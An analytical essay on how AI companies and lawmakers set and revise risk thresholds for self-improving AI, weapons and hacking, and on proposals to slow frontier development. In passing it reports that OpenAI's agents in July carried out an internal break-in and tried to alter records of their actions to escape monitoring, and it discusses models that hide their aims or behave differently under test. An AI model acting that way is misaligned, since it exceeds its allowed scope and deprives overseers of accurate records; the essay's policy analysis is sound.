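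OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps it there for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) includes one threshold for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost, and another for models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical pace.

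A company that waits to observe an acceleration will learn of it late. If OpenAI watched progress run at five times the 2024 pace for three months before declaring the threshold crossed, AI would by then have advanced as far as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The thresholds based on what a model could do avoid this delay, but they require nearly complete automation, and people could lose track of how their systems work long before automation reaches that level.

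Anthropic used to have an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It now says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

### Thresholds for weapons and hacking

For biological and chemical weapons, the companies chose similar starting points. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that might do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns people with basic relevant training, but OpenAI compares the model's help with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to people with low or medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

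Expected harm depends on the world as well as the model. If every supplier began to screen DNA orders, an unchanged model could fall below Google's threshold. This makes the definition reflect the actual danger more closely, but no test of the model alone could establish whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model had to significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model has to replace rare expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

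Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because the old threshold required a worse disaster.

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

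Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include hacking. The same ability can therefore trigger a formal rule at another company but only a case-by-case decision at Anthropic. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, so a company can still act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no promise to hold it to.

### What happened when models came close

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, notes that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI therefore approached the Critical threshold before publishing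 what crossing it would require.

OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

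The release came 27 days after the first announcement. The designation gave OpenAI a reason to add restrictions and delay some work, but it didn't keep the model off the market. Releasing the model with restrictions may be sensible if they keep criminals from using Astra's hacking skills. But restrictions on customers don't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

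Anthropic changed its policy when it was getting hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, but said that ruling out this ability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new one dropped the pledge that, whatever its competitors did, Anthropic would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

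Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace, and the company that paused could lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the indirect harm from pausing would exceed the risk that Anthropic's own models add, and the policy contains no estimate of either. The timing suggests that the approaching threshold may also have mattered, though nothing Anthropic has published shows that it did.

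Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

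OpenAI had weakened its rules in a similar way ten months earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the company had ruled out releasing a model with more than a "medium" risk, but now might release one with a critical risk if a rival had already done so. Suppose three companies would tolerate risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. If each may take as much risk as its riskiest competitor, all three can end up at 5%.

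In November, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The summary also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Critics who wanted Anthropic to stop were not satisfied, since activating a safeguard is different from slowing down.

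### Why a promised halt may come too late

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and they measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice.

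Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing, and it is often unclear who would decide. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them beforehand. This matters because safeguards take time to build. If one takes six months and the company starts only when a model crosses the threshold, the company must either stop for six months or go ahead without it. If it had started six months earlier, it might not have needed to stop.

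The policies are weakest on loss of control, where most companies list open research questions instead of safeguards. Companies can filter out requests for help with weapons, but nobody has an equally direct remedy for an AI system that hides its aims.

### Nobody agrees on what counts as loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries for a usable definition of loss of control and found no consensus. They chose not to propose a capability threshold. Without a common definition, two governments could adopt identically worded rules and still disagree about whether someone had broken them.

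Even the two definitions of loss of control with the broadest expert backing differ. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where people may regain control, while the one in the International AI Safety Report covers only cases where they have no clear way to do so. In July, OpenAI's agents arguably met the first definition but not the second, because the company shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

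A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists many alternatives, including AI that acts beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, this could include a scheduling assistant that cancels a meeting without being asked. A definition this broad would produce so many alarms that officials might stop paying attention.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult or expensive to contain. A "strict" one is permanent, such as human extinction. They separate the first two by the amount of economic damage at which American agencies treat an event as national. By that standard the July break-in was probably a deviation, even though the agents' behaviour was alarming. The scale measures what happened, so a near miss with a very dangerous system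 could rank below an expensive software failure.

Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on where an AI system works, what it can access and what it may do without asking. A hospital can limit all three without knowing whether its system is misaligned. Such limits are practical and fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. They offer less protection inside an AI company, where staff have strong reasons to give agents wide access. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their playbook because they consider it too uncertain.

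### What the laws measure

Lawmakers mostly avoided these problems by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training a model:

| Law | Whom it covers | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whose models the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk | Unclear |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Yes |
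| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, largely as in California | Largely as in California |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Computing power has a big advantage over tests of ability because a model's behaviour can't affect the measurement, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A company can also estimate in advance how much computing power training will use, and the EU requires it to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit.

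Computing power is an increasingly poor guide to a model's ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years, because 3^2.1 ≈ 10. The largest companies will stay above a limit of 10²⁶ because they keep training bigger models, but a smaller developer could eventually stay below it and build a model as dangerous as those the limit was meant to cover.

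The EU AI Act is unclear about internal deployment. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but its preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties. EU officials can ask a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the company's engineers could still use that model to help train the next one.

California law deals with this more directly. As Stelling and colleagues explain, large developers have to publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment, and a violation of it can cost them up to $1 million. This makes promises that used to be voluntary enforceable, though the penalty is very small for a company with tens of billions in revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is hard to violate.

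Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours. A loss of control counts in California only if it causes death or injury, which the July break-in did not. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to elicit such deception. This clause might apply to OpenAI's agents, which tried to alter records of their actions. The deadline doesn't help until a company recognises that an incident has occurred, which took OpenAI weeks.

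None of these laws requires a company to stop when AI can build its successor. In June, Amodei wanted the federal government to require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought stricter rules might be necessary later. If tests covered all four, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which moment is the most dangerous, but somebody would still have to set a threshold for each danger.

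### Ban it, slow it or wait

Proposals to slow AI differ mainly in how early they would take effect. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

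A ban on superintelligence would not restrict ordinary AI, which makes it easier to support. But nobody knows how far today's systems are from superintelligence. If automated research took AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months, inspectors who checked once a year could miss the whole transition. To work, a ban would probably have to restrict the research that leads to superintelligence, which would make it similar to the stricter proposals for slowing AI development.

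A 2026 statement by AI company employees on pacing the frontier concerns an earlier moment, the automation of AI research. According to Kokotajlo, the signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate a slowdown with other countries. He found it very encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the idea.

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down now, because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026 and prevention needed time to catch up. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while still restricting China's access to chips.

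Chan and colleagues propose limiting how fast AI's abilities grow, among other ways to restrain an intelligence explosion. Their summary doesn't give a figure for the limit. They also propose developing tools in advance for verifying international agreements, and having countries clarify how deterrence would work so that none misreads a rival's intentions and escalates.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of the details. Companies would assess risks when they begin to train or internally use a new frontier model, as well as when they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work, and an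 agency could extend the wait.

Amodei would block models whose abilities passed certain thresholds without matching gains in safety, rather than cap computing power. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to become dangerously capable once it improves itself. Some simple arithmetic shows how much time different waits would add, if all progress stopped during each one:

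| Wait | Time added over six generations | Extra time per generation if one normally takes six months | Extra time per generation if one normally takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 8% | 47% |
| 60 days | 360 days | 33% | 200% |
| 90 days | 540 days | 49% | 300% |

Häggström is right that 84 days is very little, but a fixed wait is useful because it slows development most when development is fastest. A 14-day wait is a small inconvenience at today's pace, while a 90-day wait during an intelligence explosion could make each generation take four times as long.

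The delay would be shorter than the table suggests, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would count as "much more capable". Safety research often makes models more useful, so the exemption for safety work could allow a lot of ordinary research.

Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* is far more restrictive. It describes a scenario that he and his co-authors recommend rather than predict. In it, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody stopped them, but the United States and China agree to avoid the race to automate AI research, make their work highly transparent to each other, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan targets the process of rapid self-improvement, so it doesn't depend on recognising a superintelligence.

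Kokotajlo acknowledges that the scenario assumes the government follows its authors' recommendations. It can help find gaps in the plan, but it isn't evidence that anyone would adopt it. He also partly regrets that hardly anything important happens in the story until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks that American regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier. Others argue that the United States can't restrain its own companies until China agrees to do the same.

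Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A verified agreement with China would address much of his concern about authoritarian states. He disagrees most with Häggström and Irving about whether people can build powerful AI safely, since a modest delay makes sense only if the extra time is enough to make AI safe.

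### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

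In early December the accord was still voluntary, and Amodei and Casar were asking Congress for a law. Amodei argued that self-regulation is not enough because one company that fails to comply could endanger everybody. An accord can still help if it gets companies used to outside scrutiny before a law requires it, but it can also do harm if legislators take the signatures as proof that they needn't act.

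Four days before the accord, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. At the end of that month, Amodei praised the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits what anyone may build.

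A hotline makes sense if the main worry is a sudden incident that a rival might mistake for an attack. It does little about gradual dependence or a secretly planned coup. For the plan in *AI 2040*, it would be at most a first step, because each country needs to verify what the other is training, which a hotline can't do.

### Influence or resemblance?

Some rules clearly grew out of particular arguments or earlier rules. Anthropic explains in its policy that it set a threshold for automated research because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed gave the same reason for their concern. The policy shows which argument Anthropic found convincing, but not who persuaded the company.

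The influence of company policies on laws is also well documented. Some companies voluntarily wrote safety frameworks before governments required them. Developers now need one to comply with the European code, and California makes large developers publish and follow one. Just as clearly, OpenAI's embedded evaluators originated in Altman's promise to match the commitment Amodei had made for Anthropic.

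Other cases show only a resemblance between proposals. Amodei writes that the White House accord "advocated similar steps" to his own, but that doesn't mean his essay caused it. Chan and colleagues proposed a speed limit two months before Amodei suggested a waiting period. One of those colleagues, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic and could easily have passed the idea on, but people at the same company might also have reached it separately. Anthropic recommends that AI companies limit what even their chief executives can do with powerful models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed something very similar to prevent AI-enabled coups, but the policy does not credit them.

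Amodei claims a more indirect influence through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals could confirm this, but so far the evidence is mainly his own account.

Outsiders could trace influence more reliably if every company published its old policies and explained each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had been weakened without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic keeps a public record of its revisions, so outsiders can see that it dropped its pledge two weeks after admitting that a threshold was becoming hard to rule out.
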